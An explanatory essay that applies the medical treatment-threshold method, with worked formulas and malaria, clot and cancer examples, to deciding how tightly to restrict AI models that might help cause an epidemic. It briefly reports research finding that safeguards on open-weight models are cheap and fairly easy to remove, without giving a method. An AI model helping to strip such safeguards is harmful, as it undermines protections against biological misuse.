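# Treatment thresholds in medicine as a model for AI biosecurity: keeping the probability apart from the decision

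## The two questions in a treatment decision, and the policy question they are applied to

The threshold approach is a method for deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. It separates two questions that doctors tend to answer together: how likely is the disease, and how likely would it have to be for treatment to be worth its harms? Physicians developed the method in the 1970s from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. The same two questions arise in AI policy, where companies and governments have to decide how tightly to restrict AI models that might help someone cause an epidemic, without knowing how likely that is.

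In *Decision thresholds*, Irwig, Irwig and Trevena (2008) describe a patient who has had a cough for several days. Antibiotics should help if bacteria are causing the cough, but otherwise the patient gets only the side effects. Nobody would take antibiotics if the probability of a bacterial infection were zero, and everybody would if it were 100%, so the sensible choice changes somewhere in between. In their example, the patient waits if the probability is under 10%, takes antibiotics straight away if it is over 90%, and has a test if it falls in the middle. They chose those figures only as an illustration.

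How likely the patient is to have a bacterial infection depends on what is going on in their chest, while how likely it must be to justify an antibiotic depends on how well the drug works, what it does to someone who did not need it, and how much this patient minds those effects. If the doctor learns that the antibiotic has worse side effects than anyone had thought, she has good reason to require a higher probability before prescribing, but no reason to think the cough is less likely to be bacterial.

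Two doctors can therefore disagree about treating the same patient without disagreeing about the diagnosis. *A system dynamics model of clinical decision thresholds*, a paper on how physicians detect developmental and behavioural disorders, applies this distinction to referrals. Physicians' referral decisions may vary because they differ in how accurately they assess patients, in where they set their thresholds, or in both.

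The action threshold, called the treatment threshold in medicine, is the probability above which acting has a better expected result than not acting. Two quantities determine it: the benefit (B), which is the net gain from treating someone who has the disease, and the harm (H), which is the net loss from treating someone who does not. When B is large and H is small, the threshold is low. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an Institute of Medicine primer, gives the example of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) who are allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. Many physicians say they would start blood thinners at a 5 to 10% chance of a clot, even though the patient probably does not have one.

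### The vocabulary

Probability here means degree of belief. The primer's glossary defines it as "an expression of opinion, on a scale of 0.0 to 1.0". A doctor who puts the chance of pneumonia at 0.3 is describing her own state of knowledge, since the patient either has pneumonia or does not. Albert (1978), in *Decision Theory in Medicine*, contrasts this with a narrower view, in which probabilities are frequencies of repeatable random events such as rolls of dice. The degree-of-belief view lets people assign probabilities to events that happen only once. Albert noted that it was very controversial at the time, but anyone who wants a probability for a kind of attack that has never happened has to accept some version of it.

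An opinion about a probability can still be a bad one if it is poorly calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a doctor gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of pneumonia, about 20 of them should turn out to have it. If 40 do, her estimates were too low. A single patient's outcome can't show this, so checking calibration requires many comparable cases with recorded outcomes, and medicine has plenty of those.

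A test can give a false positive, which is an abnormal result in someone without the disease, or a false negative, which is a normal result in someone who has it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The primer's running example is the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing taken while the patient exercises. Of 100 people with coronary artery disease, about 70 test positive, so the sensitivity is 0.70 and the other 30 are false negatives. Of 100 people without it, about 15 also test positive, so the specificity is 0.85.

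A result from a test like that changes the probability of disease but doesn't establish whether the patient has it. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% chance of the disease. Thirty have it, and 21 of those test positive. Seventy do not, and between 10 and 11 of those test positive too. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 67% chance of disease, and one who tests negative has about a 13% chance. Whether either result should change the treatment depends on the treatment threshold. If the doctor would treat at 10%, she would treat after either result, so the test could not change her decision.

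Expected value is the average result of a choice, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Albert uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. He scores staying dry in the rain at 1, getting wet at 0, carrying an umbrella for nothing at 0.9 and having no umbrella in dry weather at 1. With a 50% chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.95 and leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.5. His scores also imply an action threshold, which he does not calculate. The umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain exceeds about 9%.

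In the primer's medical case, a man with chronic pancreatitis has 20 years to live and is in constant pain. An operation would kill 5% of patients like him and relieve the pain in about 60%. He judges 20 years in pain to be worth 12 years without it. Patients who survive the operation therefore average 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12, or 16.8 healthy years, against 12 without surgery. The primer gives 16.8 as the expected value of operating, which leaves out the operative deaths. Including them lowers it to about 16, still well above 12. The surgeons had been reluctant, but they scheduled the operation.

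The 5% and the 60% in that sum are facts about pancreatic surgery that a surgeon could look up, but only the patient could supply the trade of 20 years for 12.

### Where the method came from

People have argued for centuries that a sensible person weighs both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is. Albert finds this idea in the work of the Port-Royal logicians in France. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave it a mathematical foundation in the 1940s, in a book on games and economic behaviour, and Ledley and Lusted applied it to clinical problems in 1959. Research on formal aids to clinical decisions surged in the early 1970s, as Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi recall in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*.

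Their commentary revisits the 1975 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper in which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out the treatment threshold. The paper's model is deliberately simple, with one disease, which the patient either has or does not have, and one effective treatment. The doctor must decide whether to treat while still unsure of the diagnosis. A sick patient who goes untreated loses a definite benefit, and a healthy patient who is treated suffers a definite harm. Pauker and Kassirer derived the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value.

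Their second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of running a test first, which produces two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the test-treatment threshold, she treats without testing. Between them, she tests and follows the result. In the cough example, these thresholds are 10% and 90%.

The idea of a threshold was attractive because evidence comes in degrees, while treatment is mostly a yes-or-no choice. A patient goes home either with antibiotics or without them. *Rational decision making in medicine* presents the threshold as the critical link between the evidence and the choice.

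Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, rank the threshold model among the most important advances in medical decision-making but report that clinicians have not widely used it. *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside* similarly reports that health economists use decision analysis in general all the time, but that it has not reached the patient. So the precedent from medicine is a well-developed theory with a more limited record of use.

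### The policy question

The AI models at issue include general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, and specialised models for designing biological molecules. The worry is that they could give useful help to someone who wants to start an epidemic. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path, with technical, operational and motivational barriers all along it. She adds that the risk is very hard to test across the whole path. Researchers test parts of it instead.

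The piece they most often try to measure is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do a task that comes from access to an AI model. Its size depends on what that access is compared with. Zhang and colleagues, in a 2026 paper quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, ask whether novices do better with a model than with the internet alone. To use invented figures, if 10 novices in 100 managed a task with the internet alone and 25 in 100 managed it with both the internet and a model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. Uplift is only one part of the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people try and on every other barrier in their way.

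Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and reserving some abilities for vetted users. They also hinder legitimate work, because a filter that stops a would-be attacker will also stop some biologists. The medical terms apply fairly well here. A false positive is a restriction on a model that would never have contributed to an attack, and a false negative is an unrestricted model that does contribute to one.

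Developers have had to decide on safeguards before the evidence was settled. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the evidence on biological weapons as limited and contested, and the extra safeguards on developers' most capable models as precautionary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers had added safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that their models would help novices make biological weapons. "Could not exclude" is a weak statement about probability, because it is compatible with both 20% and one in a million.

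Waiting for better evidence is also a choice, and with some models it can't be undone. Guerra's team studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once such a model is public, its developer can no longer enforce any controls, and the team found that removing the safeguards was cheap and fairly easy. Unlike a doctor who is unsure about a cough and can see the patient again in a few days, the developer can't recall weights it has already published.

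Governments are spending money on the same uncertain risk. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British research centre with up to £300 million from the state and AI companies. The announcement, quoted in Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, warns that AI systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity". That warning gives no probability. Nor can we infer from the budget how likely ministers think an attack is, because the lab will also work on vaccines and treatments, which are worth having even if no attack ever comes.

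Two kinds of threshold already exist in this field, and neither is quite an action threshold. A capability threshold describes a level of model ability, rather than a probability, at which a developer commits to add safeguards. The closest thing in medicine is the cut-off at which a laboratory flags a reading as abnormal, after which someone must still work out how likely disease is. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from older industries. British nuclear regulators, for instance, regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Koessler and colleagues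 think risk thresholds are more principled but consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions on their own.

### The claim under test

The proposal to apply the medical method to AI biosecurity is that analysts should report the probability without regard to the stakes, and that the stakes should affect only the threshold for action.

Some invented numbers show what the rule is meant to prevent. An analyst believes there is a 1% chance that releasing a certain model without extra safeguards leads to an attack. Because an epidemic would be so terrible, the officials she advises have set a very low action threshold of 2%. If she reported 1%, they would not act. But she is thinking about the deaths too, and writing 1% feels irresponsible, so she writes 3%, and they act. The deaths have now counted twice, once in the threshold and again in the estimate, and nobody reading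 the 3% can tell how much of it is evidence and how much is dread. An analyst who worries about stifling research can likewise understate the probability.

The rule allows officials to act on small probabilities. If the benefit of acting is large enough and the harm small enough, a threshold of one in a thousand is reasonable, and the officials in the example were free to choose it. But the rule forbids reaching the same decision by adjusting the probability estimate.

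The analyst's work can also be separated from the decision at a different point. Koessler and colleagues treat a level of risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, so the analyst assesses both, and whoever chooses how much risk to accept considers the benefits. Under the claim tested here, the analyst estimates only the probability, and the decision-maker weighs severity along with benefits.

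Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the medical model assumes the value of each outcome stays the same whatever the probability of disease, and that this assumption fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a second blood clot. An AI-enabled attack is an event of that sort, because the safeguards are there to prevent it. Separately, Albert cites gambling experiments in which the size of the stakes affected subjects' probability estimates, and the estimates improved when the stakes were worth nothing to them. He adds that this is not much use to medicine, where the stakes are nearly always worth something.

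Albert also distinguished decisions under risk, where people can attach at least rough probabilities to the outcomes, from decisions under ignorance, where they know the possible outcomes but have no idea how likely any of them is. He classed most medical problems as decisions under risk. The claim assumes that decisions about AI-enabled biological attack are too, because without a probability the analyst would have nothing to report and the officials would have nothing to compare with their threshold.

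## How treatment and testing thresholds are calculated

A doctor who is deciding whether to treat a patient, without knowing whether the patient has the disease, faces four possible outcomes. She gives each one a score, called a utility, for how good or bad it would be. Djulbegovic and colleagues number the scores like this:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | U1 | U2 |
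| Doctor does not treat | U3 | U4 |

The four scores can be in years of life, money or some measure of what the patient wants, but they must all use the same unit. A common unit can be hard to find. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a woman with a high-risk BRCA1 gene who is considering having both breasts removed as a precaution. It is not obvious how she should put the psychological and social harms on the same scale as her chance of avoiding cancer.

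### The treatment threshold

In these terms, the benefit of treatment is B = U1 − U3 and the harm is H = U4 − U2. If p is the probability of disease, treating has an expected value of p·U1 + (1−p)·U2, and not treating has an expected value of p·U3 + (1−p)·U4. Subtracting one from the other gives

gain from treating = p·B − (1−p)·H

At the treatment threshold, p*, this gain is zero, so p*·B = (1−p*)·H. Solving for p* gives

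p* = H / (H + B) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

If B is nine times H, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If a doctor treats ten patients who each have a 10% chance of the disease, on average one has it and gains 9 units, and the other nine lose 1 unit each, so the total benefit equals the total harm.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. It would still be 10% with a benefit of 9,000 and a harm of 1,000. It is 50% when B and H are equal, and 1% when B is 99 times H.

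B is the improvement that treatment brings, so it is small if the treatment barely works, even when the disease is severe. A severe disease can therefore have a high treatment threshold. Likewise, the threshold for an AI safeguard depends on how many deaths the safeguard would prevent, as well as how many an epidemic would cause.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work out a threshold for surgery on ovarian tumours. Their example uses ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant from the woman's age, a blood marker and ultrasound findings. They score each outcome by the percentage of women who would die or become severely ill. A missed cancer scores 95, a cancer that doctors detect and treat scores 15, needless surgery on a benign tumour scores 5, and leaving a benign tumour alone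 scores 0. Detecting and treating a cancer therefore lowers the score by 80 points, and operating on a benign tumour raises it by 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

A doctor can also reach the 6% threshold without scoring anything, by asking how many unnecessary operations she would accept to find one cancer. If she would accept 16, the threshold is 1/17, or about 6%. Wynants and colleagues suggest that a more cautious person might go as low as 1%, and that the threshold for severe illness rarely exceeds 50%, since people usually consider a missed case worse than a false alarm.

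If the scores are in money, the price of the treatment reduces B and increases H, because someone has to pay it whether or not the patient is ill. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives figures for colorectal cancer. Treating a real case gains 1.5 years of healthy life, which they value at $100,000 a year, and costs $75,000, so B is $75,000. Treating someone who doesn't have the cancer wastes at least $75,000, so H is at least that much. On those figures the threshold would be at least 50%, even if the treatment did a healthy person no physical harm.

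### Adding a test

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, the doctor can also test first and treat only the patients who test positive. Call the test's sensitivity Se, its specificity Sp and its own harm T. T covers discomfort, risk and expense, and everyone who has the test bears it. Measured against doing nothing, the doctor's three options are worth:

- Treat nobody: 0
- Treat everybody: p·B − (1−p)·H
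- Test, and treat the positives: p·Se·B − (1−p)·(1−Sp)·H − T

In the last line, testing brings the benefit only to sick patients whom the test detects, and the harm only to healthy patients whom it wrongly flags.

At the testing threshold, testing is worth exactly as much as doing nothing, so the last line equals zero. Collecting the terms in p gives

testing threshold = [(1−Sp)·H + T] / [(1−Sp)·H + Se·B]

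At the test-treatment threshold, testing is worth exactly as much as treating everybody. Compared with treating everybody, testing spares a share Sp of the healthy patients the harm of treatment, but it denies treatment to a share (1−Se) of the sick ones and adds T. The two options are equal when (1−p)·Sp·H − T = p·(1−Se)·B, which gives

test-treatment threshold = [Sp·H − T] / [Sp·H + (1−Se)·B]

With B = 9 and H = 1 again, a test with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a harm of 0.05 gives a testing threshold of 0.25/8.3, or about 3%, and a test-treatment threshold of 0.75/1.7, or about 44%. The treatment threshold of 10% lies between them.

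The table shows what each option is worth for 100 patients, depending on how likely each of them is to have the disease.

| Probability of disease | Treat nobody | Treat everybody | Test, and treat the positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −80 | −8.4 |
| 5% | 0 | −50 | 16.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| 20% | 0 | 100 | 141 |
| 60% | 0 | 500 | 473 |

In the 20% row, for instance, 20 of the 100 patients are sick. The test finds 18 of them, who gain 9 each, for a total of 162. Sixteen of the 80 healthy patients also test positive and lose 1 each. Testing all 100 patients subtracts another 5, which leaves 141.

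The test adds most at a probability of 10%, where it is worth 58 more than either alternative. Böttcher and Felder show that, in general, a test is worth most when the probability of disease equals the treatment threshold. At that threshold, a doctor without a test has no reason to prefer treating to not treating, so she has the most to gain from a test result.

### When a test is worthless

A test that cannot change the doctor's decision is worthless, even if it is free and painless. In this example, if the patient has a 60% chance of the disease, a negative result lowers it to about 16%, which is still above the treatment threshold of 10%, so the doctor should treat anyway. If the chance is 2%, a positive result raises it to only about 8%, and she still should not treat.

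*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives a real example of this. A man with typical angina (chest pain brought on by exertion) has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start medical treatment at a probability well below 76%, so neither result can change their decision to start it.

De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain the two testing thresholds in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. If the test does no harm, a positive result raises the probability of disease from the testing threshold exactly to the treatment threshold, and a negative result lowers it from the test-treatment threshold to the same point. In the example with B = 9, the two testing thresholds are 2.4% and 47%. The test's harm of 0.05 narrows the testing range to between 3% and 44%.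 For a patient at 2.7%, a positive result would change the decision, but the expected improvement is too small to outweigh the harm of testing.

The more harmful a test is, the narrower the range of probabilities in which it is worth doing. In this example the two thresholds meet at 10% when T reaches 0.63, and if T is any higher, nobody should have the test. Böttcher and Felder take a value for T from a urologist who said he would do at most ten rectal ultrasound examinations to find one prostate cancer, even if the examination were perfectly accurate. That makes T a tenth of B. In this example T would then be 0.9, which is above 0.63, so a test of this accuracy would never be worth doing.

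Much of this arithmetic predates its use in modern medicine. Böttcher and Felder point out that Charles Peirce used the same sum for tornado forecasts in 1884, adding up the profit from correct predictions and subtracting the loss from false ones. He didn't consider places where a tornado is so likely that people should take precautions without waiting for a forecast, so he had no equivalent of the test-treatment threshold.

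People can also set testing thresholds without noticing that they have put a value on the outcomes. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology recommended non-invasive tests for stable coronary artery disease when its probability was between 15% and 85%. It reasoned that these tests are wrong about 15% of the time, so outside that range doctors would make fewer wrong diagnoses without testing. As Böttcher and Felder note, this assumes that the benefit of treating a real case equals the harm of treating a healthy person, and it ignores the costs and harms of the test. If the benefit were nine times the harm, the same tests would be worth doing at probabilities between about 2% and 39%.

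### Malaria tests in rural Burkina Faso

In the early 2010s, most rural health posts in Burkina Faso had nurses but no doctor, and the only on-the-spot test the nurses had was for malaria. The World Health Organization advised testing everyone with a fever and treating only those who tested positive. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) used the threshold method to ask which patients the nurses should test. Their data came from earlier studies of the tests, covering 5,220 patients.

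Bisoffi and colleagues first considered only deaths. Untreated malaria caused an estimated 3.7 extra deaths per 100 cases in children under five, and 0.14 per 100 in everyone older, whom they called adults. A review of trials with more than 20,000 patients found no death clearly attributable to the recommended drugs, artemisinin combinations. To be conservative, Bisoffi and colleagues assumed one death per 10,000 treatments. Everyone who takes the drug runs that risk, whether or not they have malaria, so the treatment threshold is the drug's death rate divided by the rate of extra deaths from untreated malaria. The threshold is 0.3% for children and 7.1% for adults.

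They then accounted for the test's accuracy, which differed between seasons, and compared the resulting thresholds with the share of fevers that malaria caused. The thresholds in this table do not include costs.

| Patient with fever | Probability of malaria | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold | Advice, ignoring costs | Advice, counting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, dry season | 3.2% | 0.08% | 3.1% | Treat without testing | Treat without testing |
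| Child, rainy season | 63.1% | 0.2% | 3.2% | Treat without testing | Treat without testing |
| Adult, dry season | 1.7% | 1.8% | 89.9% | Neither test nor treat | Neither test nor treat |
| Adult, rainy season | 25.1% | 3% | 60.9% | Test | Neither, or give a cheaper drug without testing |

The probability that a child's fever was malaria was twenty times higher in the rainy season than in the dry season, but the advice was to treat in both, because even the dry-season probability of 3.2% was high enough to justify treatment. For adults, the advice changed with the season. If costs are ignored, the WHO's rule was right for only one of the four groups.

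A course of the recommended drug cost €2 for an adult, and Bisoffi and colleagues valued a death averted at between €525 and €3,150, based on benchmarks for cost-effective health spending. At the higher value, including costs raised the adult treatment threshold from 7.1% to 52.5%. At the lower value, the drug was not worth giving even to an adult who certainly had malaria, because preventing a 0.14% chance of death was worth only about €0.74.

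One example patient is a 19-year-old woman with a fever at the end of September, in the rainy season. Her chance of having malaria is about 25%. If someone else pays for everything, the nurse should test her. If costs count, the nurse should not test her, because the test costs €0.71 and would be worth doing only if it cost less than €0.64. The nurse should not give her the recommended drug either, because its threshold is 52.5%, well above 25%. Instead, the nurse should give her an older pair of drugs without a test, because they are about as effective in that area, cost €0.14 and have a threshold of about 10%.

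Bisoffi and colleagues acknowledge that several of their inputs are open to question, and say the method is still "rigorous and robust in itself". That is fair, but some of the advice is very sensitive to those inputs. When costs are ignored, the probability of disease in the dry season is a tenth of a percentage point below the testing threshold for adults, and a tenth of a point above the test-treatment threshold for children. The researchers assumed that the drug kills one in 10,000 patients, a rate they thought might well be too high. If the true rate were half that, the adult testing threshold would fall to about 0.9%, and adults with a fever in the dry season should be tested.

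There were also practical obstacles. Malaria transmission varies through the year, so nobody can name the exact week when nurses should switch from one rule to another. The researchers doubted that nurses could easily avoid using a test they had available, or reserve it for one age group.

### What the model assumes

The basic model allows for only two states, disease and no disease, but a patient who passes the threshold for one disease may also have another. Another patient in the malaria study was an eight-month-old girl who arrived in October with a high fever, vomiting and fast breathing. Her chance of malaria was far above the threshold, so the nurse should treat her for it. But the fast breathing suggested pneumonia, and she probably needed antibiotics too. In tuberculosis, De Rooij and colleagues describe the opposite problem. A patient with a 5% chance of the disease may seem much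 more likely to have a different one, which the doctor ought to treat first. The calculation can include the harm of missing the other diagnosis, but they warn that this is not easy.

The model also assumes a single treatment. When there are several, the decision to treat can depend on which one doctors are considering. The 19-year-old's 25% chance of malaria, for example, was too low to justify one drug but high enough to justify another. AI safeguards range from refusing a few kinds of request to not releasing a model at all, and each would need its own threshold.

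The formulas for testing use one figure for sensitivity and one for specificity for every patient. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns that a test may be less sensitive in early disease, when there are few symptoms and the probability of disease is low. Published figures can also vary widely. The primer lists 13 studies of how well CT scans detect the spread of lung cancer to the middle of the chest, with sensitivity estimates from 0.29 to 0.95. A testing threshold based on one of those studies could be wrong for a hospital whose patients resemble those in another.

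The basic formula also relies on expected utility, the rule that the best option is the one with the best average result. Under this rule, a certain loss of 1 is as bad as a 10% chance of losing 10. Some people reject that rule, and some think a death caused by a drug is worse than a death the drug could have prevented. Someone who holds the second view can enter a larger H, but the basic formula doesn't include that adjustment.

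Doctors often say they would treat only at probabilities well above the calculated threshold, and researchers disagree about whether this counts against expected utility. De Rooij and colleagues think it may not, because the usual calculations count deaths and illness but leave out other harms of overtreatment, such as the burden on clinics already short of resources. If they are right, the formula is fine but people have been using too small an H. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* instead changes the formula, by mixing expected utility with quick, intuitive judgement. In that model, a person who relied on intuition alone would ignore the test's accuracy and always treat rather than test.

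### Diseases defined by what treatment prevents

The most important assumption for biosecurity is that benefits and harms do not depend on the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how this assumption fails for a second blood clot, using a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban in patients who had already had one clot. Over 6 to 12 months, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug. The drug prevented about 81% of clots, or 5.8 for every 100 patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the increase in major bleeding at 4.8 per 100. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is slightly better than no treatment for patients like these.

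Suppose a doctor defines the disease as "another clot" and applies the ordinary formula. She divides the 4.8 bleeds by the 5.8 clots prevented and gets a threshold of 83%. Guidelines already class a 30% chance of another clot over five years as high risk, so she would treat almost nobody. She has counted the rarity of clots twice. The 5.8 is small only because most untreated patients never have another clot, and she then compares the resulting threshold with a patient's chance of another clot, which is small for the same reason.

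Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the patient's predisposition to clots as the disease, which is certain, and asking a different question: how likely must another clot be, without treatment, for the drug to be worth taking? The threshold is then

harm of treatment / share of events that treatment prevents

This gives 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. The trial's patients had a risk of 7.1%, so they should take the drug, which agrees with the simple comparison of clots and bleeds.

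This is the version of the formula that suits AI safeguards. An analyst should estimate the probability of an attack without the safeguard, and account for how well the safeguard works when setting the threshold. If she estimated the probability with the safeguard in place, an effective safeguard would lower her estimate and so appear unnecessary.

### Why one threshold cannot suit everyone

Pauker and Kassirer assumed the same benefit and harm for every patient, but patients differ widely in how they weigh bleeds against clots. According to research cited by Djulbegovic and colleagues, most people consider a major bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold for the blood thinner from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, so their threshold is 0.3%. Others would accept no extra bleeding, so for them the drug is never worth taking. Two patients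 who both have a 2% chance of another clot can therefore be right to make opposite choices.

For prostate cancer, Böttcher and Felder cite a typical treatment threshold of 20% for a biopsy, and calculate that testing is then worthwhile for men whose probability of cancer is between roughly 10% and 50%. A German man of 65 has a 6.2% chance of developing the disease in the next ten years, which is below that range, so he should not have the test. They find that testing men over 65 would be reasonable only if the benefit of a biopsy were more than ten times its harm, though some men may well feel that it is.

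The threshold also depends on circumstances. Wynants and colleagues point out that when specialists have long waiting lists, a false positive does extra harm by delaying treatment for someone who needs it. Invasive surgery calls for a higher threshold than a referral for a scan. Even widely accepted thresholds can change. In 2013 American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and a later guideline from another American body raised it again. The threshold for a single patient can change within days. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that it moves as the patient gets better or worse, because withholding treatment is more dangerous when someone is severely ill.

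Choosing the threshold that produces the fewest errors still involves a judgement about harms, because it treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, and almost nobody thinks they are. For ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, that threshold is 31%. In the data that Wynants and colleagues used, 41% of the tumours were malignant. Out of 1,000 such women, a threshold of 31% would miss about 49 cancers and lead to 89 needless operations. Their own threshold of 6% would miss only 8 cancers but lead to 230 needless operations, about 100 more errors in total. By their scores, though, the 41 extra cancers missed at 31% would leave about 33 more women dead or severely ill, while the operations avoided would spare about 7.

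The method used to set a threshold can matter as much as the values behind it. *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* compared five ways of setting the threshold at which hospital inpatients should get drugs to prevent clots. One of them inferred a threshold of 0.55% from what physicians actually prescribed. Across the five methods, the thresholds differed more than tenfold, and the share of patients who counted as high-risk differed more than a hundredfold. An agency that published a single threshold for AI safeguards would have to defend its method as well as its values.

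Wynants and colleagues conclude that a threshold should not be part of a prediction model. They argue that building a model, checking its predictions and choosing a threshold are separate tasks, and that researchers should report how a model performs at a range of thresholds. Clinics with and without long waiting lists can then act differently on the same probabilities. The biosecurity proposal is similar in that several decision-makers would use the same estimate.

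The threshold depends only on benefits and harms when the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Otherwise, the best threshold also depends on how common the disease is and how well the model distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. For example, someone who knows that the estimates run too high may have to raise the threshold to compensate, and the threshold then no longer reflects values alone.

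## What happens when the probability is wrong

A doctor who has chosen her threshold well will still treat the wrong patients if her probabilities are wrong. Suppose the benefit of a treatment is nine times its harm, so the threshold is 10%. She uses a risk calculator on 1,000 patients, and it gives each one twice their true risk.

| Patients | True risk | Calculator's figure | Patients who have the disease |
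|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | 4% | 8 |
| 300 | 6% | 12% | 18 |
| 200 | 15% | 30% | 30 |
| 100 | 40% | 80% | 40 |

With accurate figures, she would treat the 300 patients in the last two rows. With the doubled figures, she also treats the 300 whose true risk is 6%. Eighteen of them have the disease and gain 9 units each, or 162 in total, while the other 282 lose 1 unit each. The calculator's error therefore causes a net loss of 120 units. All of that loss comes from the second row, because doubling the other figures doesn't move them across the 10% threshold.

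She could make the right decisions without correcting the calculator by raising her threshold to 20%. That works here because the calculator misstates every risk by the same factor and she knows that factor.

### Calibration and discrimination

The calculator in this example is badly calibrated, but it ranks the patients in exactly the right order. Ranking ability is called discrimination and is separate from calibration. The C statistic, its usual measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher figure than a randomly chosen patient without it. A C statistic of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Doubling every figure leaves the C statistic unchanged, so a high C statistic is no evidence that 12% of patients given a risk of 12% have the disease.

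A calculator can also be well calibrated but discriminate badly. If it gave each of the 1,000 patients a risk of 9.6%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 96 of them have the disease, but it would be useless for choosing whom to treat.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit is a single score for the decisions that a set of probabilities leads to:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

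TP is the number of people treated who have the disease, FP is the number treated who do not, n is the number assessed, and p* is the treatment threshold. At a threshold of 10%, p*/(1 − p*) is 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out the benefit of one useful one. For every 1,000 patients, the doubled calculator leads to 88 useful treatments and 512 needless ones, a net benefit of 0.088 − 0.512/9, or 0.031. Accurate figures would lead to 70 useful treatments and 230 needless ones, a net benefit of 0.044. The difference of 0.013 is equivalent to losing 13 useful treatments per 1,000 patients.

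Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, credit Vickers and Elkin with introducing decision curve analysis in 2006. Since patients and doctors disagree about thresholds, the analyst plots the net benefit at many thresholds as a curve. She adds curves for treating everybody and treating nobody, because a doctor could do either without a calculator. This table gives the net benefit, multiplied by 1,000, at four points on each curve for the example.

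| Threshold | Accurate figures | Doubled figures | Treat everybody | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61 | 61 | 48 | 0 |
| 10% | 44 | 31 | −4 | 0 |
| 25% | 20 | −7 | −205 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −20 | −808 | 0 |

The doubling does no harm at a threshold of 5%. At 10%, the doubled figures are worse than accurate ones but still much better than no calculator. At 25% and 50%, the doctor would do better to ignore the calculator and treat nobody.

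Researchers call a model clinically harmful if, at some threshold, it does worse than the better of those two simple policies. Van Calster and Vickers showed in simulations in 2015 that miscalibration can make a model harmful. The Framingham score, an American calculator of heart disease risk, is a real example. As Rothblum and Yona recount, Collins and Altman tested it in 2012 on a large group of British general practice patients. It overestimated risk in both men and women, and using it was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher.

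A bad model can do worse than treating everybody or worse than treating nobody, depending on the direction of its error. If it overstates every risk, anyone it puts below the threshold really is below it, so leaving those people untreated is correct and the model can't do worse than treating everybody. It can do worse than treating nobody, but only at thresholds above the overall rate of disease, which is 9.6% in the example. If the model understates every risk, it can't do worse than treating nobody, but it can do worse than treating everybody at thresholds below the overall rate. Understatement is therefore the more worrying error when missing a case is so harmful that the threshold is very low.

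### Choosing a threshold when the estimates may be wrong

The doctor could easily correct for the calculator's error by raising the threshold to 20%, because she knew that it doubled every risk. More often, she knows only that its figures could be too high or too low by some amount. Rothblum and Yona work out what she should do in that case.

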